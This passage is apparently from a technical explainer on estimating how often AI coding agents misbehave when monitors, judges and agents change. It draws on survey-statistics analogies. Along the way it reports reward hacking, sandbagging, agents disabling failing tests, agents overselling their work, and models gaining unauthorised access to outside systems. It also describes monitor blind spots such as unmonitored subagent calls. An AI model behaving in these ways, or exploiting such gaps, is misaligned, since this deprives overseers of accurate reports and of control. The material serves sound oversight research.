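F is the flag rate among n monitored sessions, and T is the estimated true rate. Sp is the specificity, estimated from m₀ sessions that people have labelled harmless, and Se is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ labelled real cases. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties from the flags, the labelled harmless sessions and the labelled real cases.

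The next table gives each term's contribution to the standard error of the month 2 estimate, in percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, so the contributions don't add up to it directly.

| Source of uncertainty | 1,000 harmless and 100 real cases labelled | 44,000 harmless and 200 real cases labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags in 100,000 sessions | 0.03 | 0.03 |
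| Labelled harmless sessions | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Labelled real cases | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Combined | 0.22 | 0.05 |

With 1,000 harmless labels, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 0.8%, so the estimate is nearly useless. The second column is based on the number of harmless labels needed to reduce the standard error of specificity to 0.03 percentage points, about a third of the change the company wants to detect. That standard error is the square root of Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀, so m₀ must be 0.996 × 0.004 / 0.0003², or about 44,000 harmless sessions.

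Even if the company labels this many sessions separately for each monitor, the fall from 0.5% to 0.4% is only about 1.3 standard errors, which isn't enough to establish the improvement. With perfectly known error rates it would rise only to 2.1, because 100,000 sessions a month contain only a few hundred cases.

Small calibration sets can also give false confidence. A monitor with a specificity of 0.996 flags none of 100 harmless sessions two times out of three, and the formula would then treat its specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues guard against this by adding one imaginary correct label and one wrong one to each calibration group before calculating the interval, and they adjust the flag rate in a similar way. They tested the method in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test items and 200 labels. Intervals based on raw judge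 scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it close to 95% of the time. The simulations varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points, so they are a weak test of the method for behaviour as rare as the coding agent's.

They also give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between harmless and real items, based on a pilot of about ten of each. The ratio of harmless to real items should be roughly (1/F − 1) times the square root of (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se). For month 2, that means 26 harmless sessions per real case. However, the rule uses the flag rate, F, in place of the true rate, and the month 2 flag rate is almost twice the true rate. Using the true rate gives a ratio of about 50 to 1.

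A company that can obtain 44,000 human labels may not need the monitor to estimate the rate. If people labelled 44,000 randomly chosen sessions and counted the real cases, the standard error would be 0.03 percentage points, lower than the 0.05 from the corrected flag rate. Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the judge helps most when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For rare misbehaviour, measuring specificity this precisely is therefore useful mainly if the company can reuse the figure in later months.

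### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

A cheaper design doesn't require knowing the monitor's sensitivity or specificity. Reviewers read every flagged session and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The company counts the real cases among the flagged sessions, then adds an estimate of the missed cases, calculated by multiplying the share of real cases in the sample by the number of unflagged sessions.

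In month 2, reviewers would confirm 360 of the 758 flags. A sample of 10,000 of the 99,242 unflagged sessions would contain about four real cases, each representing about ten, so the estimated total would be 400. This would take fewer than 11,000 reviews and give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Sampling only 2,000 unflagged sessions would give a standard error of about 0.05 points, which the earlier method needed 44,200 labels to achieve.

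The saving is possible because reviewers read the flags and remove the false alarms directly, which eliminates most of the uncertainty about specificity. The remaining uncertainty comes from missed cases, which are hard to estimate from a small sample. A sample of 2,000 would contain none about 45% of the time. The company would then estimate 360 cases, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as about 510.

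If the company uses this design in both months and reviews 10,000 unflagged sessions each time, the fall is about 1.8 standard errors. It is 2.2 if the company only wants to know what happened in those particular 200,000 sessions, not how the two agents would behave in general. The roughly 21,000 reviews thus provide suggestive evidence of an improvement.

If the monitor gives scores, the company can sample more heavily from sessions just below the threshold and weight each sampled session by the number of sessions it represents. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a monitor can give a very low score to a session it should have flagged.

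The design relies on accurate reviewers. If they wrongly label one harmless session in 1,000 as a case, the sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false cases, and the company will add around 100 cases that never happened. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent case in the unflagged sample, preferably without knowing whether the monitor flagged it.

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to correct a large number of machine labels with a small human-labelled sample. In its simplest form, which Lee and colleagues call the difference estimator:

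true rate = flag rate in all sessions + (real-case rate − flag rate) in the labelled sample

A random sample of 10,000 sessions from month 2 would contain about 76 flags and 40 real cases. The correction is therefore −0.36 percentage points, which lowers the flag rate from 0.76% to 0.40%.

For month 2 this simple form is slightly worse than ignoring the monitor. Its precision depends on how often the monitor and the reviewers disagree, which is in 438 of 100,000 sessions, while the precision of a plain human count depends on the number of real cases, which is only 400. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the monitor a weight:

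true rate = real-case rate in the labelled sample + weight × (flag rate in all sessions − flag rate in the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple form, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.47 for month 2. With that weight and 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for human labels alone. Reviewing all the flags takes a similar number of labels and works better, because a random sample of 10,000 contains only a tenth of the flags. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for common behaviours.

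These methods also differ in when old labels remain usable. Lee and colleagues show that the difference estimator is biased if the true rate in the labelled sample differs from the true rate in the data being corrected. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works when these rates differ, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new agent can change all three, so it is safest to label new sessions from each period.

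### What MALT shows about monitor accuracy

There are few published measurements of monitors on realistic agent sessions. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released one of the larger test sets, MALT. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. The two main behaviours in it are reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task instead of solving it as intended, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

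People reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained a behaviour of interest. METR found some of the misbehaving runs by searching existing transcripts for odd scores and suspicious keywords. But it produced 1,505 runs by instructing a model to misbehave. Another model then removed mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. On the reviewed runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour while flagging 5% of the benign runs.

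Whether a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 is good enough depends on the true rate of misbehaviour. If it labelled all the reviewed runs, about 97% of its flags would be correct, because most of those runs contain misbehaviour. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would flag 5,400 of 100,000 sessions, and only 425 of those flags, about 8%, would be correct.

Such a monitor would track trends poorly. If the true rate halved to 0.25%, the flag rate would fall only from 5.4% to 5.2%. A drop in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4.8% would lower the flag rate by about the same amount. The false-alarm rate estimated from the 1,014 reviewed benign runs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the corrected rate would have a standard error of more than 0.8 points, which is larger than the true rate of 0.5%.

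The other 8,229 runs don't solve this problem, because METR presumes they are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If all the mislabelled runs contain misbehaviour and the monitor catches 85% of it, using the 8,229 runs to measure specificity would roughly double the apparent false-alarm rate to 10%. METR reports its monitoring results only for the reviewed runs.

Monitors inside AI companies have to flag a much smaller share of transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that a monitor at Anthropic flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Since false alarms cannot outnumber flags, its specificity on that traffic must be at least about 0.998. We cannot infer the sensitivity of a monitor this selective from MALT's 80% to 90%. METR sees significant room for improvement where an operator can accept only a few false positives.

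METR also cautions that the prompted examples are often obvious and that the natural ones lack variety. It does not treat the share of misbehaving runs in the dataset as an estimate of how common misbehaviour is, because it searched for such runs.

### Measured misbehaviour in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, estimates how common some kinds of misbehaviour are in actual use. Transluce ran an LLM judge over about 8,600 sessions, some from its own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions between open-source developers and coding agents.

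It looked for two behaviours. An agent oversells if it makes the user believe its work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. It evades monitoring if it weakens or bypasses a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a failing test. Either behaviour counts as severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

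| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor evasion, all | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Counting every instance of overselling gives a rate 19 times as high as counting only the severe ones.

To validate the judge, Transluce tested the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand, and compared results with a small hand-labelled set. It then had a different company's model argue against each severe verdict, and revised the instructions where the two models' verdicts differed. These checks probably made the judge more accurate, but they do not provide the sensitivity and specificity that the Rogan-Gladen formula needs. They also focused on false alarms among cases judged severe, so they give little information about severe cases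 the judge missed.

The missing error rates matter when the flag rate is this low. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.80, a flag rate of 1.9% would imply a true rate of 2.4% with perfect specificity, but only 1.1% with a specificity of 0.99. The study is good evidence that severe misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the rate is 1.9% of sessions rather than 1% or 3%.

The sessions are not independent either. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review, whereas many sessions have no checks for an agent to evade. If that user had left the dataset, the severe rate could have dropped to little more than 1% without any change in the agents.

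Transluce warns against using its results to compare models, because each model worked on a different and non-random set of sessions. The overselling rate is 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% for Opus 4.6 and 17% for Opus 4.7, but the first figure comes from only 37 sessions and the last from 46. Monitor evasion moves in the opposite direction, rising from 6% for Opus 4.5 to 16% for Opus 4.6. Transluce says a proper comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each agent. A comparison over time would have a similar problem because SWE-chat keeps collecting new sessions, so anyone repeating the study later would also be measuring a different mix of users and tasks unless they reran the judge on the original sessions.

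### Whether measured accuracy carries over to a new agent

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses exam questions with known answers to test judge invariance, the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another. The language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and LLM judges graded their answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the estimates were very different when Mistral Large was the judge.

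| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and showed the wrong model as the clear winner. The correction divides by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), a measure of judge quality, so a mismatch between models adds more error when the judge is poor. Here, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

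The paper recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. This check can reveal a problem, but it can also miss one. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

AI companies face a harder version of this problem because they have few confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour on which to measure sensitivity. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have published instead. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. OpenAI also cites the fact that its monitor caught every case employees reported, but GovAI says this is weak evidence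 if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Suppose half of all cases are blatant, and the monitor catches all of those but only a fifth of the subtle ones. If employees report only blatant cases, the monitor's sensitivity will be 100% on the reported cases, but its true sensitivity will be 60%.

Testing the monitor on synthetic attacks doesn't depend on what employees notice, but these attacks may be easier to detect than real misbehaviour. Suppose the coding agent's new monitor catches 90% of synthetic cases but only 45% of real ones. It would flag 578 sessions in month 2, and the company would estimate the true rate at 0.2%, half the actual figure. A new agent that hides its actions better could also lower the corrected rate, even if it misbehaves just as often.

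GovAI also points out that flagging is only the first step. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and later filters discard half of the flagged attacks, the whole pipeline has a sensitivity of 45%. GovAI therefore wants companies to report the share of attacks that reaches reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that only about 50 of Anthropic's 100,000 weekly flags go to a person. Most of the discarded flags may well be false alarms, but a count of human-confirmed cases could not exceed about 50 a week, however badly the agents behaved.

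Readers can easily mistake a test of one part of a monitoring system for a test of the whole. For example, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic amended the document to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

A sensitivity test does not cover sessions that the monitor never receives, either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all traffic outside Claude Code, as well as calls to subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). It also notes that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

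Anthropic missed an incident in this way in one of its own investigations. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but the search left out a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic could not have worked out from the first search's results how many cases lay outside that search.

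Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions can help reveal a drop in sensitivity. If the coding agent's monitor really caught only 45% of cases in month 2, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain about 22 real cases instead of four. But reviewers have to recognise those cases, and METR thinks some forms of sandbagging are probably undetectable from transcripts.

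## Running the old and new instruments side by side

An operator can measure how much of a change in the flag rate came from the monitor by having the old and new monitors both score sessions from the old and new agents. This requires no human labels, whereas estimating a monitor's error rates takes thousands.

### Splitting the rise between monitor and agent

The coding-agent company has already published two of the four readings. It gets the other two by running the new monitor on month 1's sessions and the old monitor on month 2's.

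| Flag rate | Old monitor | New monitor | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent | 0.499% | 0.848% | +0.349 |
| New agent | 0.439% | 0.758% | +0.319 |
| Difference (points) | −0.060 | −0.090 | |

The new agent gets fewer flags than the old one under either monitor, and the new monitor raises more flags than the old one on either agent. The published comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, so it mixes the effect of changing the agent with the effect of changing the monitor.

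Two routes connect those cells. If the company changes the monitor first, the flag rate rises by 0.349 points and then falls by 0.090 when the agent changes. If it changes the agent first, the rate falls by 0.060 and then rises by 0.319. Both routes add up to the published rise of 0.259 points. Averaging each change's effect across the two routes gives +0.334 points for the monitor and −0.075 for the agent.

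The routes disagree by 0.030 points because the new monitor is more sensitive. The new agent takes 100 fewer unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions. The old monitor would have flagged 60 of those and the new one 90, so the same improvement removes 30 more flags under the new monitor. Those 30 flags depend on both changes together, and giving half to each is only a convention. In general:

disagreement = change in true rate × difference between the monitors' (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

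Here that is 0.1 × 0.298, or 0.030 points, which is small next to the monitor's share, so the choice of convention hardly matters. It would matter if the agent appeared to improve under one monitor and get worse under the other. The two monitors would then probably be detecting different kinds of behaviour. The company should in that case publish both columns and read the sessions on which the monitors differ, because an average would hide the conflict.

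The agent's share is still measured in flags. The true rate fell by 0.1 points, or 20%, but the flag rate fell by only 12% under the old monitor and 11% under the new one, because it includes false alarms, which stayed almost constant. To convert a column's difference into a change in the true rate, the company has to divide it by that monitor's sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the old monitor, this is 0.060 / 0.598, or 0.1 points.

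This conversion is much less sensitive to error than correcting each month separately, because when one monitor scores both agents, its false-alarm rate cancels out of the difference. The error of 0.001 in specificity that distorted the Rogan-Gladen estimate for month 2 leaves the estimated fall between the agents at 0.1 points.

The cancellation still depends on judge invariance. If the new agent misbehaved as often as the old one but hid it better, so that each monitor's sensitivity dropped by 10 percentage points, the flag rate would fall by 0.050 points under both monitors. Agreement between the columns is therefore weak reassurance, especially if the two monitors are built on related language models.

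### Rescoring transcripts or rerunning the old agent

The easiest way to fill the top right cell is to run the new monitor over month 1's stored transcripts. These come from that month's real customers and tasks, so only the monitor differs along the row.

But the archive must hold everything that the new monitor normally reads. If the monitor normally reads the agent's written reasoning but the company stored only the commands, the rescored rate will probably be too low, and the new agent will look worse by comparison. The company can test for this by having the new monitor score some current sessions live and then again from the archive, which should give matching results.

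Developers often tune a new monitor on old transcripts, and it may do unusually well on those, so they don't belong in the comparison. Comparison is also harder if the old monitor blocked actions. If it stopped an agent at its first attempted deletion, the transcript contains no second deletion for the new monitor to find.

Rescoring also can't show what the old agent would have done with month 2's work. If fewer sessions had production credentials in month 2, both columns of the table would show a fall, and the company would wrongly credit it to the new agent. If the logs record which sessions had credentials, the company can compare the agents on those sessions only.

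Otherwise it has to rerun the old agent on month 2's tasks. This requires a working copy of the old agent and a sandbox where it can repeat the tasks without touching customers' systems. The agent may behave differently in the sandbox. Rerunning is therefore more suitable for fixed test suites than for live traffic, where rescoring is usually better.

### The parallel survey of US unemployment

The US Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month, produces the official unemployment rate. In January 1994 the government replaced the survey's questionnaire, which had barely changed since 1967, and moved interviewers from paper to computers. To see how this would affect the figures, it first tried the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households from July 1992 to December 1993, while the main survey kept the old one.

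*Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* (Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb) reports that the unemployment rate for 1993 averaged 7.3% in the parallel survey and 6.8% in the main survey, a difference of 0.5 percentage points with a 90% margin of error of 0.2. After allowing for other differences in design, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the redesign to raise the rate by 0.56 points, of which 0.10 came from new population weights.

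In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method, and the parallel survey switched to the old one until the budget ran out in May. If the new method added half a point, the parallel survey should then have given the lower rate, but it still gave the higher one.

Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explained this by adding a second effect. Let M be the effect of the new method, and P the effect of being in the parallel survey, whichever method it used. The gap between the surveys (parallel minus main) is then:

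before the swap: P + M

after the swap: P − M

Half the sum of the two gaps is P, and half the difference is M. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model to 20 months of data and estimated P at 0.41 points and M at 0.079, with a standard error of 0.076 for M. The 90% interval for M, the method's effect, runs from about −0.05 to 0.20 points. The first comparison had put it between 0.3 and 0.7. The two intervals don't overlap because the first margin covered only sampling error, and most of the gap came from how the parallel survey was run.

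Nobody knows exactly what caused P. Supervisors said that interviewers on the parallel survey had fewer households to cover, so they had more time to pursue those that did not respond at first. The samples also differed, and people may have behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment.

An AI company can easily make the same mistake if it tries out a new monitor in a separate pipeline, with longer time limits, complete transcripts and engineers who fix every failure the same day. A simple safeguard is to run the old monitor in the trial pipeline too. If its flag rate there differs from its rate in production on the same sessions, the pipeline caused the difference. Dippo, Kostanich and Polivka, in *Effects of Methodological Change in the Current Population Survey*, likewise recommend that a parallel survey copy the main survey's whole environment, including the training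 and experience of its interviewers.

The revised estimate assumes that each method worked equally well in both surveys, before and after the swap. This is questionable because three quarters of the households had answered under the other method only a month earlier, and the government had to hire and train almost 65% of the parallel survey's staff in less than two months. Polivka and Miller reply that if earlier interviews had contaminated the answers, the gap should have shrunk or reversed by May, but it did neither. This is reasonable evidence against contamination, though five months is a short time to test it.

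The new method barely changed the total but had large effects within it. It reduced the share of unemployed people classed as new to the labour market by 38%, partly through a change of definition, and raised the unemployment rate of men aged 65 or older by 69%. It also raised the share of women with jobs by 0.84 percentage points and lowered the share for men by 0.25 points. Similarly, a new AI monitor could find more deletions and fewer improper uploads while the total stays the same, so a company should fill in the two-by-two table for each kind of unauthorised action.

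### How many sessions to score twice

Suppose both monitors score the same 5,000 sessions from the new agent. The old monitor flags 22 and the new one 38, and 15 sessions are on both lists. The difference between the two counts comes from the 7 sessions that only the old monitor flags and the 23 that only the new one flags. The 15 that both flag and the 4,955 that both pass do not affect it.

If the monitors had the same flag rate, those 30 sessions would split about evenly. The standard error of the difference would be the square root of 30, or about 5.5, so the observed difference of 16 is 2.9 standard errors. This calculation is McNemar's test. If each monitor had scored a different batch of 5,000 sessions, the standard error would have been the square root of 60, or 7.7, and the same difference would be only 2.1 standard errors. The extra noise comes from chance differences in how many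 suspicious sessions each batch contains. To match the paired test, each monitor would need its own batch of 10,000 sessions, for a total of 20,000 instead of 5,000.

Comparisons between agents benefit less from pairing, because two agents never produce the same session. With 100,000 sessions from each agent, the new agent's improvement is 2.0 standard errors under the old monitor and 2.2 under the new one. The company can be certain that the new monitor raised the flag rate but unsure whether the new agent lowered it. Giving both agents the same tasks helps only if misbehaviour is concentrated in particular tasks.

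How long the overlap should last depends on the precision the company needs. At the level of agreement in this example, estimating the monitor's effect to within a fifth would take about 56,000 double-scored sessions, and estimating it to within a tenth would take about 225,000. At 100,000 sessions a month, the overlap would last a little over two weeks for the first estimate and a little over two months for the second.

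These figures assume independent sessions, but sessions from one customer often resemble each other. In an example from Polivka and Miller, a standard statistics program gave a standard error of 0.075 points for the April 1996 unemployment rate. Allowing for the survey's design raised it to 0.107 points, which is equivalent to losing half the sample.

An overlap should also be long enough to include ordinary variation over time. During 1993 the monthly gap between the two unemployment surveys ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points, so a single month could have suggested almost no effect or a very large one. However, a longer overlap would not have removed the effect of the parallel survey itself. Dippo and colleagues point out that such an experiment provides only one observation for each of the two treatments, however many households take part.

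LLM monitors add noise because the same monitor can flag a session on one run and pass it on the next. The company can measure this noise by scoring a batch twice with the same monitor. If the old monitor gives different results on 10 of the 5,000 sessions, and the new one is about as noisy, then roughly 10 of the 30 disagreements between the two would have occurred even if the monitor hadn't changed. Scoring the same 5,000 sessions ten times averages out the monitor's noise, but reducing the sampling error requires more sessions.

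An operator may want to use the overlap to convert old figures to the new scale. Polivka and Miller published both amounts to add and factors to multiply by, and recommended the factors for comparisons over long periods. Neither is exact for a monitor, because both change with the true rate. The new monitor's reading for the old agent is 0.349 points higher than the old monitor's, or 1.70 times as high. If the true rate were 2%, it would be 0.80 points higher, or 1.57 times as high. A conversion is therefore safest near the rates at which the company measured it. It applies only to totals and can't show which sessions the new monitor would have flagged.

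### Changing one thing at a time

The company could have avoided much of this work by releasing the monitor and the agent separately. If the new monitor had started on the 1st and the new agent on the 15th, the flag rate would have gone from 0.499% to 0.848% and then to 0.758%. The first change would be due to the monitor and the second to the agent, apart from any effect of changes in customers' work between the two dates.

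A staggered rollout deals with that exception. The company randomly assigns accounts to several groups, gives each group the new agent on a different date, and uses the same monitor for all of them. A holiday or a sudden change in the kind of work customers do would affect every group at once. If the flag rate falls in each group just after that group switches, the new agent is by far the most likely cause.

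The unemployment survey introduced a new questionnaire and moved interviewers from paper to laptops at the same time. Cohany and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of the two changes, because the government couldn't afford to put the old questionnaire on laptops and the new one was too complex to use on paper.

The effects of changing a monitor's individual parts are easier to separate. If the new monitor has a different model, prompt and threshold, the company can run all eight combinations of old and new parts over the same archive without affecting any customer. It can then average each part's effect over the six possible orders of change, as it did before with two orders.

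### When there is no overlap

Losing part of the old instrument or the old data still leaves a useful comparison.

| What the company still has | What it can compare | Agent's effect on the flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 1 transcripts and the old monitor | Both agents under both monitors | −0.075 points on average |
| Month 1 transcripts only | Both agents under the new monitor | −0.090 points |
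| The old monitor only | Month 1's published rate with the new agent's rate under the old monitor | −0.060 points |
| The old agent only | New runs of both agents on the same tasks | Depends on the tasks |
| None of these | Indirect evidence only | No direct estimate |

In the last case, the company can use an interrupted time series. It fits a trend to the readings before the change, extends the trend past that date, and treats the gap between the forecast and the actual readings as the effect of the change. That gap also includes the effects of everything else that happened on that date. The method is therefore useful if only the monitor changed, but if the company released a new monitor and a new agent together, it can't show how much of the 0.259-point rise came from each.

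Government statisticians tried a version of this in 1994. In *Predicting the National Unemployment Rate that the "Old" CPS Would Have Produced*, Tiller and Welch fitted a model to 216 months of data. The model used the survey's own trend and seasonal pattern, along with unemployment insurance claims and employers' payroll figures, neither of which depended on the new questionnaire. For January 1994, the new survey gave an unemployment rate of 7.3% before seasonal adjustment. The model predicted that the old survey would have given 6.9%, with a 90% interval of about 6.6% to 7.2%.

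According to Polivka and Miller, modelling of this kind put the effect during 1994 at only about 0.08 points, although that 0.4-point gap had seemed to support the original forecast of a large jump. They treat the 0.08 as support for their own estimate of 0.079. The match is less exact than it looks because the 0.08 includes the effect of the new population weights, which alone added about 0.10. Both results still suggest an effect far below half a point.

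Forecasts also become less precise with time. The standard error in Tiller and Welch's model doubled from 0.17 points in January to 0.34 in October. Few AI metrics have close to 216 earlier readings, and a trend fitted to six monthly flag rates would be little more than a guess.

An AI company can also look for a comparison metric that the new monitor did not affect, such as how often customers restore deleted files from a backup. A fall from 50 to 40 restores per 100,000 sessions would be consistent with a 20% improvement in the agent, but the evidence would be weak because a difference of 10 between counts this small is only about one standard error. The comparison would also be misleading if the new monitor blocks deletions, because restores could then fall without any change in what the agent attempts.

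Hansen and colleagues had no overlap when they studied the rise in autism diagnoses in Denmark (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2015). They had to work from a register of diagnoses that doctors had made under the rules of the time. According to Science News' *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses caused by reporting changes*, they followed all 677,915 people born there from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. Diagnoses rose fivefold, to about 1% of the children born at the end of the 1980–1991 period.

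The instrument had changed twice. The Transmitter's *Rise in autism fueled mainly by diagnostic changes* explains that until 1994, Danish doctors used a manual that classed autism as a subgroup of schizophrenia, then switched to one that gave it a separate category with broader criteria. In 1995 the register also began to include children seen only as outpatients. In AI monitoring terms, the definition changed in 1994 and the coverage in 1995.

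The children were between about 2 and 14 years old when the rules changed, so the younger ones spent much more of their childhood under the new rules. The researchers estimated how likely children were to receive a diagnosis before and after the two changes. Science News reports that the changes accounted for 60% of the increase, while The Transmitter says "up to 60 percent".

A fivefold rise to 1% means the rate started at about 0.2%. If 60% of the 0.8-point rise came from the new rules, the rate would still have reached about 0.5% without them. The new rules could therefore account for most of the increase even if diagnoses would have more than doubled without them.

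The remaining 40% may not be a real increase in autism. In Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism*, Erik Parner calls it the part that "we cannot explain", and it could include other changes in how families and doctors noticed the condition. The 60% could also be too high. If parents happened to become more aware of autism in the mid-1990s, comparing the years before and after 1995 could mix part of that effect with the effect of the new rules.

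When evidence like this is unavailable or too weak, the company can still calculate bounds on the number of real cases. Suppose it has lost the old monitor and month 1's transcripts but kept the review records, which show that reviewers confirmed 300 of the 499 flags. If the reviewers were right, there were at least 300 real cases in the 100,000 sessions. The records set no useful upper limit because they don't cover the sessions that the monitor passed. If the company can argue from earlier tests that the old monitor caught at least half of all cases, the upper limit is 600.

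The true rate in month 1 was then between 0.30% and 0.60%. The rate in month 2 was 0.40%, so the agent could have become anything from a third worse to a third better. It improved only if the old monitor missed more than a quarter of real cases, because 300 confirmed cases at a sensitivity of 0.75 imply 400 real ones. Anyone claiming an improvement therefore needs evidence that the old monitor's sensitivity was below 0.75.

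## Replacing the LLM judge that assigns the scores

Replacing an LLM judge that scores transcripts, for example from 0 to 10 for how well an agent behaved, can raise or lower every score. It can also change how the transcripts rank, or give nearly all of them the same score. Most of the evidence comes from three preprints from the second half of 2026, whose judges scored research proposals, student essays and chatbot answers, so it is less certain how far the results apply to agents' conduct.

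### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write the score s that version v of a judge gives to item x as:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The judge multiplies each assessment by a weight (w), adds up the results, and adds an offset (b) that is the same for every item. The function g converts this total into the final score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. Each version has its own w, b and g.

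In an invented example, a judge scores coding sessions on whether the agent stayed within its authorisation and whether it reported its work honestly. The old version of the judge weights authorisation at 0.7 and honesty at 0.3.

| | Session A | Session B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | 8 | 5 |
| Honesty | 2 | 9 |
| Old judge's score | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| New judge with an offset 1 point lower | 5.2 | 5.2 |
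| New judge with the weights swapped | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| New judge with a nearly flat g | 7 | 7 |

A lower offset shifts every score down by the same amount. If the company flags sessions that score below 6, it now flags both of these, but adding one point to every new score restores the old result.

Different weights change the order of the items. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new ones, because it would have to turn an old score of 6.2 into 3.8 for one session and 7.8 for the other. Zhang and Yang prove that, in their model and for a varied enough set of items, a single increasing conversion exists only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

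A nearly flat g reduces the resolution. Very different sessions get the same score, and the company cannot recover the difference from the scores.

All three changes affect the flag rate. A stricter judge gives lower scores to the same items, so it catches more real cases and raises more false alarms. A judge that has lost its resolution flags almost everything or almost nothing. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, so the flag rate hardly changes when the true rate does.

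### Three replacements tested on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested old and new versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. The models scored 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed for soundness and flaws. The anchor set contained 48 of these proposals, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 unselected. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, tests and analysis code for each stage before they saw any of that stage's scores.

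The table gives each shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in SD.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on the wider pool | Separation | Top 30% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
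| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Only Gemma shifted toward stricter scoring, and its shift on the wider pool was small enough to be due to chance. These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient on the middle third (by 0.20 SD) and the strongest third (by 0.43 SD). It was also the best of the six judges at matching the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. An operator would therefore have good reason to adopt it, but its scores would not be comparable with the old version's.

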